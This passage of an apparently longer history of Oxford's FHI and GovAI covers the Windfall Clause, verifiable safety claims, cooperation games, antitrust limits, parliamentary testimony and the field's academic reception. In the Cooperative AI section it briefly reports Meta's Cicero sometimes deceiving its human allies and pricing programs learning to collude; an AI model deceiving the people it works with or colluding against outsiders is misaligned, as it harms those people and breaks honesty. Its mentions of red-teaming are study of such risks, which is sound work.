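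Other legal systems may be less favourable. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what English courts could do if a company broke its promise. They can award damages to compensate for a loss, or order specific performance, which makes the company do what it promised. The clause is worth little if neither remedy would produce the money. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, this analysis is part of a series on seven common-law jurisdictions, which its author shelved in 2023.

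A company that earned more than 1 per cent of world output might also be powerful enough to defeat or corrupt the people trying to enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested requiring the company to pay its opponents' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help it win in court. They admitted that no contract could solve this problem if the rule of law broke down.

### Evasion, investors and legitimacy

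O'Keefe and colleagues addressed the obvious ways a company could avoid paying. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the profits of the whole group. If it paid the money to shareholders first, it would break the rules on dividends, which require a company to allow for its debts. If it sold its AI system to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. They expected lawyers to find other loopholes.

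Competition for investors is a harder problem. People who buy shares hoping for enormous profits will prefer companies that have not promised to give those profits away, so the clause could put companies that adopt it at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving the public's representatives non-voting shares instead of cash, while letting the company sell new investors shares with a better claim on windfall profits. This would help the company raise money, but each new issue could leave less for the public.

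An early promise costs little, but it becomes more expensive as a company's prospects improve, so the companies most likely to earn a windfall have the most to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this and called the project urgent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* presents a formal model with more optimistic results. Firms in the model benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. Sharing the windfall makes losing the race less bad for a firm, much as lower enmity does in the 2013 race model. The model may not reflect how real boards make decisions.

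O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three ways to spend the money: a fund whose experts choose cost-effective projects, a trust that benefits everyone alive equally, and teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Experts might do more good with each dollar, but the people affected would not have elected them. Equal shares are easier to defend, but the $163.9 billion in the example, divided among about 8.2 billion people, comes to only $20 each, which would not replace anyone's wages.

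O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes set by elected governments are often more legitimate than the clause, and thought a well-designed global tax should replace it if governments ever agreed on one. They defended the clause because it was easier to achieve and could send money across borders. They also conceded that it shares only the profits and leaves the company in control of the technology, which is a serious gap for anyone mainly worried about concentrated power.

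### What companies had offered by October 2026

No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, but several have offered to share their wealth in other ways. OpenAI had limited its investors' returns even before GovAI published the report. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's non-profit, according to Vox's 2023 article *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*. OpenAI also helped to fund the report, and by 2023 two of the report's six authors, O'Keefe and Leung, worked there, while Dafoe was at Google DeepMind. These connections made it easier for the idea to reach the companies, but they were also a reason for readers to check how demanding its terms were.

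OpenAI gave up the cap when it reorganised in 2025. That September, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the non-profit would keep control of the business and receive shares worth more than $100 billion. It received 26 per cent, valued at about $130 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The non-profit gained a very large asset immediately. But a fixed stake earns the same share of profits however large they become, whereas under the cap the non-profit's share would have grown if profits became extreme.

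Anthropic announced a plan closer to the Windfall Clause on 18 October 2026. If its stockholders approve, it will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that the fund could receive a further 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested both using shares and linking the gift to market value. The first 5 per cent would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation investors were considering. Unlike payments under the illustrative clause, it doesn't depend on record profits.

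The two differ most in who can enforce the promise. Under the Windfall Clause, a separate organisation would have a contractual right to the money. Anthropic will wholly own its fund, and its board will decide whether to add the extra shares. The company has promised to report on the fund's work and not to use its shares for lobbying, but the fund's legal form does not require it to publish tax returns or spend a minimum amount each year, as an American charitable foundation must. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it hard to judge because "it's all so abstract", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

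Control over the money could also affect the AI race. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that chief executives who expect to decide how to spend a windfall have another reason to win it. A commenter pointed out that the schemes in GovAI's report avoid this by giving the money to bodies outside the company. The objection therefore applies more to a fund that the company owns.

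Other proposals involve governments or direct gifts. Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives proposed that each leading American developer give 5 per cent of its equity to a fund, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*. The fund would be like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income and pays dividends to residents. Altman also discussed a public wealth fund with Senator Bernie Sanders, Fortune (2026) reported. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's plan by promising one SpaceX share to every child in America, a gift The National valued at about $10.7 billion. Both ideas would mainly benefit Americans, rather than the people in other countries whom O'Keefe and colleagues especially wanted to reach.

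### Claims that outsiders can check

A promise to share profits or test a model carefully is worth more if other people can find out whether the company has kept it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), led by OpenAI researchers, explored ways to make this possible. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to verify. A company could instead say that an outside team had spent two weeks trying to get dangerous instructions from a model, and let that team publish what it found.

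The report recommended ten mechanisms in three groups. Here is one from each:

| Group | Mechanism | What it would let an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | An independent audit | Whether the company ran the safety tests it describes, without making its secrets public |
| Software | An audit trail, meaning a log of how people built, tested and used a system | What happened before an accident, and who approved each step |
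| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Whether a project used roughly as much computing as the developer says |

The other institutional mechanisms were red teams that attack a system to find its faults, payments to outsiders who report faults, and shared records of incidents. The software group also included research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, and on ways to train models without exposing private data. The remaining hardware proposals were secure chips and more computing power for universities, whose researchers can hardly check a claim about a large model if they can't afford to run one.

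The institutional mechanisms have been put into practice the most. Companies now routinely use red teams, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders who found ways around their models' safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Astra, and METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. A public database of AI incidents has existed since 2020. But outside testers usually depend on the company for access.

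Governments have adopted parts of the other two groups. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and it already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power they used for training, though the developers still supply that figure themselves. Chips with secure modes are on sale, but no regulator routinely uses them to confirm what a company has trained.

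Verification is limited because companies choose which claims to make, and better tools cannot change that. A developer could prove that it had protected its users' data and say nothing about whether its model helps criminals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged that verifiable claims are only part of responsible conduct, and that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly.

### Checking a secret without revealing it

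A company may fear that an auditor will leak its model, and the auditor may fear that the company will train the model on the test questions if it sees them. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) suggested a way to address both concerns. The paper grew out of more than two years of discussion among researchers connected with GovAI and OpenMined, a community that develops privacy software. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at FHI, proposed the name "structured transparency".

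Structured transparency means arranging who can learn what, from which information, and for what purpose. In the auditor's case, this would require five guarantees:

- Neither side sees the other's secret, whether the model or the questions.
- Nobody can work out those secrets from the published score.
- The auditor can confirm that the company supplied the model it actually sells.
- Both can confirm that the computer calculated the score correctly.
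- Neither can change the rules or release more information alone.

Cryptography can provide some of these guarantees and secure chips can provide others. The same methods could let a medical researcher learn from hospital records without reading any patient's file. They offer finer control than either publishing a model or keeping it secret, but they cannot show whether the auditor asked good questions. The paper described the tools as incomplete solutions.

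### Cooperation as a problem of incentives

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the pressure to skimp on safety as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a simple game that illustrates this, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out. The numbers give the value of each result, first to A and then to B.

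| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing is better for A in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both rush and each gets 1. They would each have got 3 if both had tested.

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to payoffs in the game. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual caution (the 3), lose less by being cautious alone (the 0), gain less by exploiting a cautious rival (the 4), and lose more if both rush (the 1). The fifth factor is trust, meaning how likely each company thinks the other is to cooperate.

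Trust alone can't help in the original game. But suppose fines and angry customers reduce the reward for rushing past a careful rival from 4 to 2. A company that expects its rival to test with probability *p* now gets 3*p* on average by testing and 1 + *p* by rushing. Testing is better if *p* is more than one half. Rules can therefore make reassurance effective, and a record of verified claims could provide it.

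Askell and colleagues recommended correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which fits the recommendation to work together on research. The forum can organise joint safety research but cannot make a member delay a model.

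The approach assumes that companies would prefer to take less risk if their rivals did the same, which Askell and colleagues believed was true of many companies. Reassurance about rivals would not make a company careful if it didn't care about harm to outsiders.

### The limits set by antitrust law

Even willing companies may run into antitrust law, which O'Keefe also studied in connection with national security. In the Windfall Clause report, he and his colleagues noted that regulators sometimes investigate cooperation between competitors. They added that the US Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust enforcer, had accepted that joint social responsibility projects can be valuable without harming competition.

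The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they publish safety research or adopt the same test, they can still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement not to release a model before a certain date removes some of that competition, and a court could see it as a cartel. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society claimed, low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

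That is close to the argument for slowing an AI race. Companies that wanted to slow down together would face less legal risk if a law required it, or if the government at least clearly permitted it. Companies can also use the legal risk as an excuse not to cooperate, even on joint research that the authorities would probably allow.

### AI systems that can cooperate

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), GovAI's joint report with DeepMind researchers, applied the study of cooperation to machines. It called for research on systems that can cooperate with people and with one another, and on tools that help people to cooperate. A self-driving car, for example, has to share a road with drivers who have their own plans, so being good at steering is not enough. The report emphasised four capabilities:

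- **Understanding:** predicting what others will do and working out what they want and believe.
- **Communication:** exchanging reliable information, even when each side could gain by lying.
- **Commitment:** making promises or threats that others have reason to believe.
- **Institutions:** creating rules, such as voting systems or ways to track reputations, that make cooperation worthwhile for a whole group.

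The testing game shows why commitment matters. Suppose A hands its decision to a program that B can read and A can't change. The program tests if B tests and rushes if B rushes. B then gets 3 if it tests and 1 if it rushes, so B tests and both get 3. The payoffs in the table haven't changed, but A has gained by giving up its freedom to take advantage of B.

The same ability can be used for coercion. A could instead use a program that rushes unless B both tests and pays A 1.5. B gets at most 1 if it refuses and keeps 1.5 if it pays, so it pays, and A gets 4.5. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* recognised this danger, along with the danger that machines might cooperate against everyone else. Companies that fix prices, for example, cooperate for their own benefit at their customers' expense. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues found that simple pricing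 programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating or being instructed to do so.

Research on the subject has since grown. A new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, began to fund it in 2021. Its 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, gave much more attention to the dangers, and divided them into failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero gave a striking example of the first two capabilities by playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. Its designers tried to make it honest, but other researchers who read its messages found that it sometimes deceived its human allies.

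## The documentary record of engagement with governments

Before 2021, FHI and GovAI staff spoke to legislators and officials in London, Helsinki, Brussels, Washington and New York. Readers can check some of the results in hearing transcripts and official reports.

An invitation shows only that somebody wanted to hear from a researcher. Researchers who give evidence present an argument to officials, and a citation shows that officials noticed it. It is much harder to show that a researcher changed a decision. For that, the final text should contain a distinctive proposal from the researcher that officials had not already planned or heard from many other people.

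### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The best-documented case is the inquiry into robotics and AI that the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned only 12 witnesses, including Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI. The institute also sent a joint submission with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

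On 24 May he gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which published the transcript as *Oral evidence* (2016). He told MPs that the average expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He advised them not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. But institutions tend to stay as people first set them up, so he wanted any rules for current systems to remain workable if those systems became radically more capable.

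His other suggestions were fairly general. He wanted more research on how to understand a system's decisions, and thought a person should remain "meaningfully in the loop" when a decision was important enough. He said that letting machines decide to kill might be a natural line not to cross, but he was not sure. When an MP asked who should write the rules on patient data, he said he did not know the best process. The Future of Humanity Institute emphasised in its notice about the evidence that governments should not act as if AI had a clear upper limit.

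### What the committee adopted

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, cites FHI's evidence, quoting Cotton-Barratt on transparency, health data and Britain's strengths. The table compares three of FHI's points with the committee's text.

| Subject | FHI's evidence | The committee's text | Who else made the point |
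|---|---|---|---|
| A new body | A "Warnock-style" commission | A standing commission to identify principles, advise the government and foster public dialogue | Future Advocacy and Nesta made similar proposals |
| Who should take part | AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries | A broad membership, including lawyers, philosophers, scientists, industry and the public | A Microsoft witness wanted industry, government, charities and users |
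| Britain's position | Britain leads research on AI's implications | Britain is "world-leading" in considering AI's implications | The committee also cited two computing bodies |

There is little evidence that FHI's submission was decisive in the first row, though the outcome looks like a success for FHI. The name "Warnock" refers to Baroness Warnock, who led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Nick Jennings of the Royal Society had praised the same inquiry earlier on the day Cotton-Barratt spoke. Warnock's inquiry was also temporary, while the committee wanted a permanent body. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had proposed a body closer to what the committee wanted, with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution.

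Cotton-Barratt's testimony weakens the link further. An MP asked him whether AI needed a council in addition to the one the government was already planning on data science ethics. He answered that data science might be about the right level for now, and that Parliament could return to the question in a few years. The committee went further than FHI's witness on this point.

The claim about British leadership is easier to trace because the committee attributed it to Cotton-Barratt. The committee also named FHI and the Cambridge centre as examples and repeated the point in its summary. This is good evidence that a witness affected the wording of an official report, but he was describing his own institute's field, and the sentence did not commit anyone to a policy.

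The committee could only make recommendations. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government's response to January 2017. The government did not create a standing AI commission of the kind the committee wanted. In November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had some of the same advisory duties. By then the Royal Society and the British Academy had also called for a national body to oversee the use of data, so FHI was at most one of many influences on that decision.

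### The Lords and less formal advice

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) invited submissions of up to six pages from anyone, so sending evidence required no special access. AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017) reported that the committee had published 200 items by October.

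Giving evidence in person was a greater distinction than submitting it in writing. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists Bostrom with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge as the witnesses for questions 1 to 8, the first of the inquiry. But he did not go into the risks, according to a commentary from The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank. FHI's written evidence explicitly addressed long-term safety and offered help with policy, and the commentator urged the Lords to accept. If this account is right, FHI made its most distinctive point only in writing, alongside about 200 other submissions.

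Bostrom had also spoken in Parliament that summer. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists him as one of four speakers at a meeting on 19 July 2017 about how to make AI safe for humans. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal association of MPs and peers, and its meetings are not committee hearings. The chair, Lord Rees, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he already thought the subject important.

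FHI had also advised British officials before GovAI existed. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, wrote a chapter on existential risk from new technologies for the government chief scientific adviser's 2014 annual report. Sandberg adds that several junior researchers later took temporary posts in government to advise on technology policy. He does not describe their advice, so his account does not show whether officials followed it.

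### The report with Finland's foreign ministry

FHI had a closer working relationship with Finland. FHI took part in a workshop on existential risk that the Global Priorities Project held with the Finnish foreign ministry, and the project published *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* in 2017. Cotton-Barratt was one of its six authors.

The report's three main recommendations were to develop rules for geoengineering research, to plan and rehearse international responses to a severe engineered pandemic, and to build support for reducing existential risk in general. The report discussed AI, but none of these recommendations was specifically about it. The report is therefore stronger evidence that a foreign ministry took existential risk seriously than that FHI influenced AI policy.

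A ministry that helps to organise a workshop is more involved than one that only invites a speaker, but this does not mean it has adopted the workshop's conclusions. No known document links this work to the Finnish president's call in September 2026, nine years later, for international control of frontier AI.

### Brussels

GovAI reported two contributions to the European Parliament in 2018. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of its subcommittee on security and defence, which examines policy but cannot pass laws. Brundage wrote a chapter for *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection published by the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit, which supplies members with analysis.

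Brundage's chapter made a case for "conditional optimism", arguing that AI could greatly improve human life if people dealt successfully with the technical, ethical and political problems of developing it. This differs from the common picture of FHI researchers as only warning governments. The chapter expressed Brundage's own view, and the Parliament did not endorse that view by publishing it.

In February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that proposed an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules that would give people confidence in AI. Stefan Torges, Anderljung and the GovAI team responded to the consultation that year. According to GovAI's summary, their submission concentrated on the ecosystem of trust and related international efforts, and said the measures could reduce risks to Europeans' safety and rights.

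| Requirement for high-risk AI | White Paper, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable training data | Proposed | Required |
| Records of how a system works | Proposed | Required |
| Information for users | Proposed | Required |
| Accuracy and robustness | Proposed | Required |
| Human oversight | Proposed | Required |

The European Union therefore adopted the core of what GovAI supported. But the Commission had proposed these requirements before GovAI responded, and it received more than 1,200 responses to the consultation, so the agreement between the submission and the law is no evidence of influence. A change between the White Paper and the Act that matched a recommendation few others had made would be better evidence, but GovAI claimed no such change in its annual report.

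### Washington

GovAI stated in its report for 2019 that Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner had testified to "the US Congress" about AI in China. They testified on 7 June 2019 before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. Congressional leaders appoint the commission's 12 members, who are not legislators. GovAI's wording is understandable, but it slightly overstates how close the witnesses were to lawmaking.

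The distinction matters for judging their influence because the commission could include a witness's argument in its annual report to Congress, but Congress could ignore it. Ding's research gave the commissioners reasons to doubt that China was overtaking the United States, but since several witnesses testified, it is unclear whose evidence, if any, changed anyone's mind. Toner was also working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, so GovAI cannot claim sole credit for her testimony.

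GovAI also led a joint response to the US government's request for advice on AI standards, with the Future of Life Institute and research centres at Berkeley and Cambridge. Cihon wrote most of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published the resulting plan in August 2019, telling agencies to take a larger part in setting standards and to support research on trustworthy AI. These aims fit Cihon's general case for standards but, as with the White Paper, the government had already chosen its direction. In February, before the agency requested comments, a presidential order had asked for a plan to support reliable and trustworthy systems.

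Export control policy moved away from the group's advice. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe published doubts about such controls in 2019, which may have affected how some officials thought about software, but the United States still imposed controls on chips in 2022.

In January 2020 GovAI hosted a workshop on AI and international stability with the Center for a New American Security. The centre employs many former officials but is not part of the government. GovAI listed the event without naming participants or results. The workshop may have given researchers useful contacts, but these are hard to connect with any later decision.

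### The United Nations

The largest claim about access in Sandberg's final report on FHI is that Bostrom was invited to address the 70th United Nations General Assembly on international security and AI. The report includes a photograph dated 7 October 2015. Bostrom spoke at UN headquarters, but at a side meeting during the Assembly's session, not to the Assembly itself. Georgia's diplomatic mission organised the meeting with a UN research institute on crime and justice.

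Other work at the UN concerned different risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie represented FHI at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva in December 2017, and Ord wrote a section on existential risk for the UN's *Human Development Report* in 2020. Many governments read the report, but it is advisory, and a contributor's essay does not bind the agency that publishes it.

### How reliable FHI's own account is

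Sandberg says that FHI's policy work and its impact grew in the years before the pandemic. As evidence of the work, he names eight staff whom the British Parliament invited to speak. Independent records confirm that Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom appeared, but the list as a whole is weak evidence of AI governance work before 2021, because Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson worked on biological risks and Michael Cohen testified on AI in 2023.

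Michael Osborne, another of the eight, testified to the 2016 inquiry. The transcript of his 28 June session, also titled *Oral evidence* (2016), lists him as an associate professor in machine learning at the University of Oxford and does not mention FHI. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which funded much of FHI's early work, likewise described his research on automation separately from FHI's evidence. MPs had no obvious reason to see him as an FHI witness, though counting him as one is defensible because researchers often have several affiliations.

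Sandberg's best evidence of impact dates from 2021, just after the period covered here. That year a British minister spoke favourably of a report on national resilience that FHI had co-written, and the prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the UN. Citations by people in power are stronger evidence of influence than a committee appearance, but neither one shows that the government changed a decision about AI.

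The errors in these accounts all make the group look somewhat closer to power than it was. Such errors are common in annual reports and institutional histories, and nothing suggests that anyone intended to mislead. But the record is also biased in the other direction, because private advice leaves few public documents. An official might drop a bad idea after a conversation with Dafoe and never mention it. The available evidence does not show that the group affected a major AI decision before 2021, but it does not rule that out.

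### Why the group held back

This was partly because the researchers did not know what to recommend, as Cotton-Barratt told MPs. On Dafoe's theory of impact, pressing for weak proposals early could also use up credibility that experts would need later.

FHI also saw its role as opening up neglected subjects, which others could take over once the subjects matured. Sandberg says it favoured a form of advocacy after it had important insights, and that staff worried about press coverage because it took time and could spread misunderstandings. In AI governance a misunderstanding could do harm, as critics of talk about an AI race had warned.

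The group's own arguments also support the opposite view, that it did too little. Dafoe argued for starting research early because governments are slow, which is equally a reason to start asking for a treaty or a regulator early. Cotton-Barratt's point about institutions also favours acting early, since a government that waits for certainty may have to work with arrangements others designed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy noted FHI's limited policy experience, so the group's caution may have partly reflected a lack of the skills needed to do more.

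Others thought Bostrom already had too much access. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who spoke at the same parliamentary meeting in July 2017, complained on her blog that he had been "gifted the slot after mine" at an event. Bryson (2018) listed two things in his talk that she would have corrected if she had spoken after him. Her complaint illustrates an advantage that well-known authors have. They can present a disputed view to legislators who lack the knowledge to challenge it, and may leave before another expert can reply.

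Bryson sent evidence to the Lords committee and advised the parliamentary group on AI, so Parliament did hear from Bostrom's critics. MPs also did not depend on FHI to raise extreme risks. At their hearing in May 2016, the committee's chair quoted Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" in her first question, before any FHI witness had spoken. But Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. FHI may have influenced politicians' concerns more through that bestselling book than through its formal evidence, although hearing records cannot measure this.

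## Reception in political science and AI ethics, and influence on the field

Sandberg gives FHI much of the credit for founding AI governance as a field. He says that after the governance program began in 2017 and Dafoe wrote the first research agenda, the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". This fairly describes the community that studies the politics of very advanced AI, but it is too broad for AI governance in general. In 2017 Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, both connected with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, published "A Layered Model for AI Governance". Lawyers, computer scientists and civil servants were already working on parts of the subject under other names.

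### Journals, conferences and forums

GovAI's research lists for 2019 and 2020 cover 23 different works, including five conference papers that appear in both years. GovAI lists seven of the 23 as papers for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, so its most frequent outlet was a conference that AI ethics researchers also used.

Six of the 23 works appeared in journals of political science or international policy, but three of them are about other subjects. According to GovAI, Dafoe and his co-authors wrote about women's suffrage and peace for *International Organization*, assurances in a crisis for the *Journal of Politics*, and provocation for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The other three are the articles on offense and defense in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and on strategic assets in *Security Studies*, and Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, a paper about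 technology in general, in *Global Policy*.

Dafoe could clearly publish in his discipline's leading general journals, but his AI work appeared in more specialised ones. The publication lists do not show why. Editors may have rejected papers on the subject, or the group may never have submitted any.

Much of the group's best-known work did not go through a journal. GovAI published the research agenda, Ding's report on China and Cihon's paper on standards itself, which was quicker but meant that no independent editor chose the reviewers. Group members wrote other pieces for effective altruists. Dafoe's essay on how research affects decisions and Garfinkel's on the history of economic growth both won prizes from the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020. The prizes show that people who already cared about the subject admired the work, but they are little evidence of its standing among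 political scientists.

The group did reach people outside this circle. Its guide to writing impact statements for the NeurIPS conference had more than 14,000 views, while the conference received about 12,000 abstracts that year. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Diane Coyle and Joseph Stiglitz spoke at one of its webinars, and Bruce Schneier gave a public talk in Oxford.

### What political scientists took from the agenda

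A research agenda by scholars outside the group offers good evidence of its academic influence. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) set out what political scientists and lawyers should study about international AI rules. They present their article as a complement to earlier calls for research, including Dafoe's, and cite him on the danger that a race will lead states to neglect safety. They also cite Ding on China, Leung on historical comparisons, and a later study of the Baruch Plan by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe.

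Tallberg and colleagues draw more on Cihon, Maas and Kemp. They describe AI governance as a "regime complex", the international relations term for the kind of fragmentation those three studied, and cite their work in support. They then suggest questions that scholars have asked about other regime complexes, such as how states choose between competing forums.

But they organise their agenda around three standard explanations from international relations (power, interests and ideas) rather than Dafoe's categories of technical landscape, politics and ideal governance. For example, the European Union's desire for strict AI rules could be explained by its large market, which lets it set standards for foreign companies (power), by what member states gain from common rules (interests), or by European norms about privacy and rights (ideas).

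Tallberg and colleagues thought existing research on global AI governance was mainly descriptive or concerned with policy, and had rarely tried to explain why particular arrangements arise. This is a reasonable criticism of much of GovAI's work. The group had theories about why developers race and which assets states care about, but it wrote less about why governments had created the AI institutions that existed.

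Tallberg and colleagues class Dafoe's agenda as focused on outcomes. Researchers who take this approach start with a danger or a benefit and look for rules that would prevent or secure it, while those who study procedures ask who makes the rules and by what right. Suppose experts from five countries ran an agency that prevented every serious AI accident. The outcome would be excellent, but most of the people living under the agency's rules would have had no say in them. The label fits imperfectly, because Dafoe's agenda also covers ideal governance, though only in outline. Tallberg and colleagues also found that AI ethicists had mostly studied particular applications, and that normative work on global AI governance was "surprisingly sparse".

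### Citations, handbooks and syllabi

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled a bibliography of AI safety research from 2016 to 2020, in which FHI had by far the most citations for strategic and other non-technical work. The bibliography covers work that its compilers considered relevant to safety, so the count reflects FHI's standing among researchers concerned with AI safety. A count based on political science journals could give a very different result.

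*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* is better evidence of academic acceptance. Its seven editors include Baobao Zhang and the economist Anton Korinek, a GovAI affiliate, and Dafoe wrote a chapter introducing the field. A major academic publisher therefore treated the subject as established and GovAI's people as authorities on it. However, people from the group helped choose the contents, so the handbook is not independent evidence of the group's importance.

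GovAI also produced a syllabus on AI and China in 2020. This shows an effort to shape teaching, but nobody seems to have counted how many university courses used it.

### The other origins of AI governance

Several other groups shaped what people now mean by AI governance. Some started long before FHI took up the subject.

| Origin | Early work | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | The EU's 1995 directive limited decisions made solely by computer; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in 2018 | Legal rights for individuals, and regulators who can impose fines |
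| Fairness research | Workshops from 2014; a 2018 study of how facial analysis programs misjudged darker-skinned women | Tests for bias, and standard documents describing data and models |
| AI Now Institute | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017 | Impact assessments for public agencies, and attention to workers and corporate power |
| OECD and EU principles | Both bodies issued principles or guidelines in 2019 | A shared vocabulary of "trustworthy" AI that governments could adopt |
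| Cambridge's centres | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012 and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016 | Joint work on extreme risks and present-day ethics |

Most of what a bank or hospital calls AI governance comes from these traditions. Its staff check whether a system treats groups differently, record where the data came from and protect personal information. GovAI's influence is easier to see in work on the most capable models, which deals with dangerous capabilities, international verification and competition between laboratories.

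Official activity grew quickly, before either part of the field had settled its theories. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory of 154 AI initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. Most governments started with the ethicists' concerns. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategy documents very commonly include long sections on ethics, which they consider an unusual success for a new area of technology policy.

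By 2021, some computer scientists saw the work on advanced AI as a separate area of research. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field that looks at technology on "a much longer and wider timescale", and gives research on AI arms races as an example. It traces discussions of AI policy to AI safety. This fits GovAI's history but leaves out the older legal and ethical traditions.

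### Do future risks displace present harms?

The most common objection from AI ethics is that focusing on extreme future risks draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Tallberg and colleagues recount how an Australian scheme for detecting mistaken social security payments wrongly issued 400,000 debts. In the Netherlands, an algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty through mistaken demands to repay child benefits. Legislators have limited time, and time spent on superintelligence is not available for such cases. Critics add that companies can seem responsible by warning about distant catastrophes while neglecting faults in products they already sell.

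In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that public concern is a fixed quantity. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of parliamentary time, newspaper space or research money, which are limited.

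The effect on funding is the hardest to judge. Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI would have displaced work on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that work, which its stated priorities make unlikely. Displacement is more plausible inside a company or government office with one small budget for everything called AI safety.

### A small and wealthy community

A second objection concerns who decided what the field should study. It comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former supporter of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They argue that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-like abilities, has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They believe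 that racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes persist among the people pursuing AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

They named the outlook they criticise TESCREAL. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, explains that the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these labels fit FHI. Bostrom, for example, was a prominent transhumanist.

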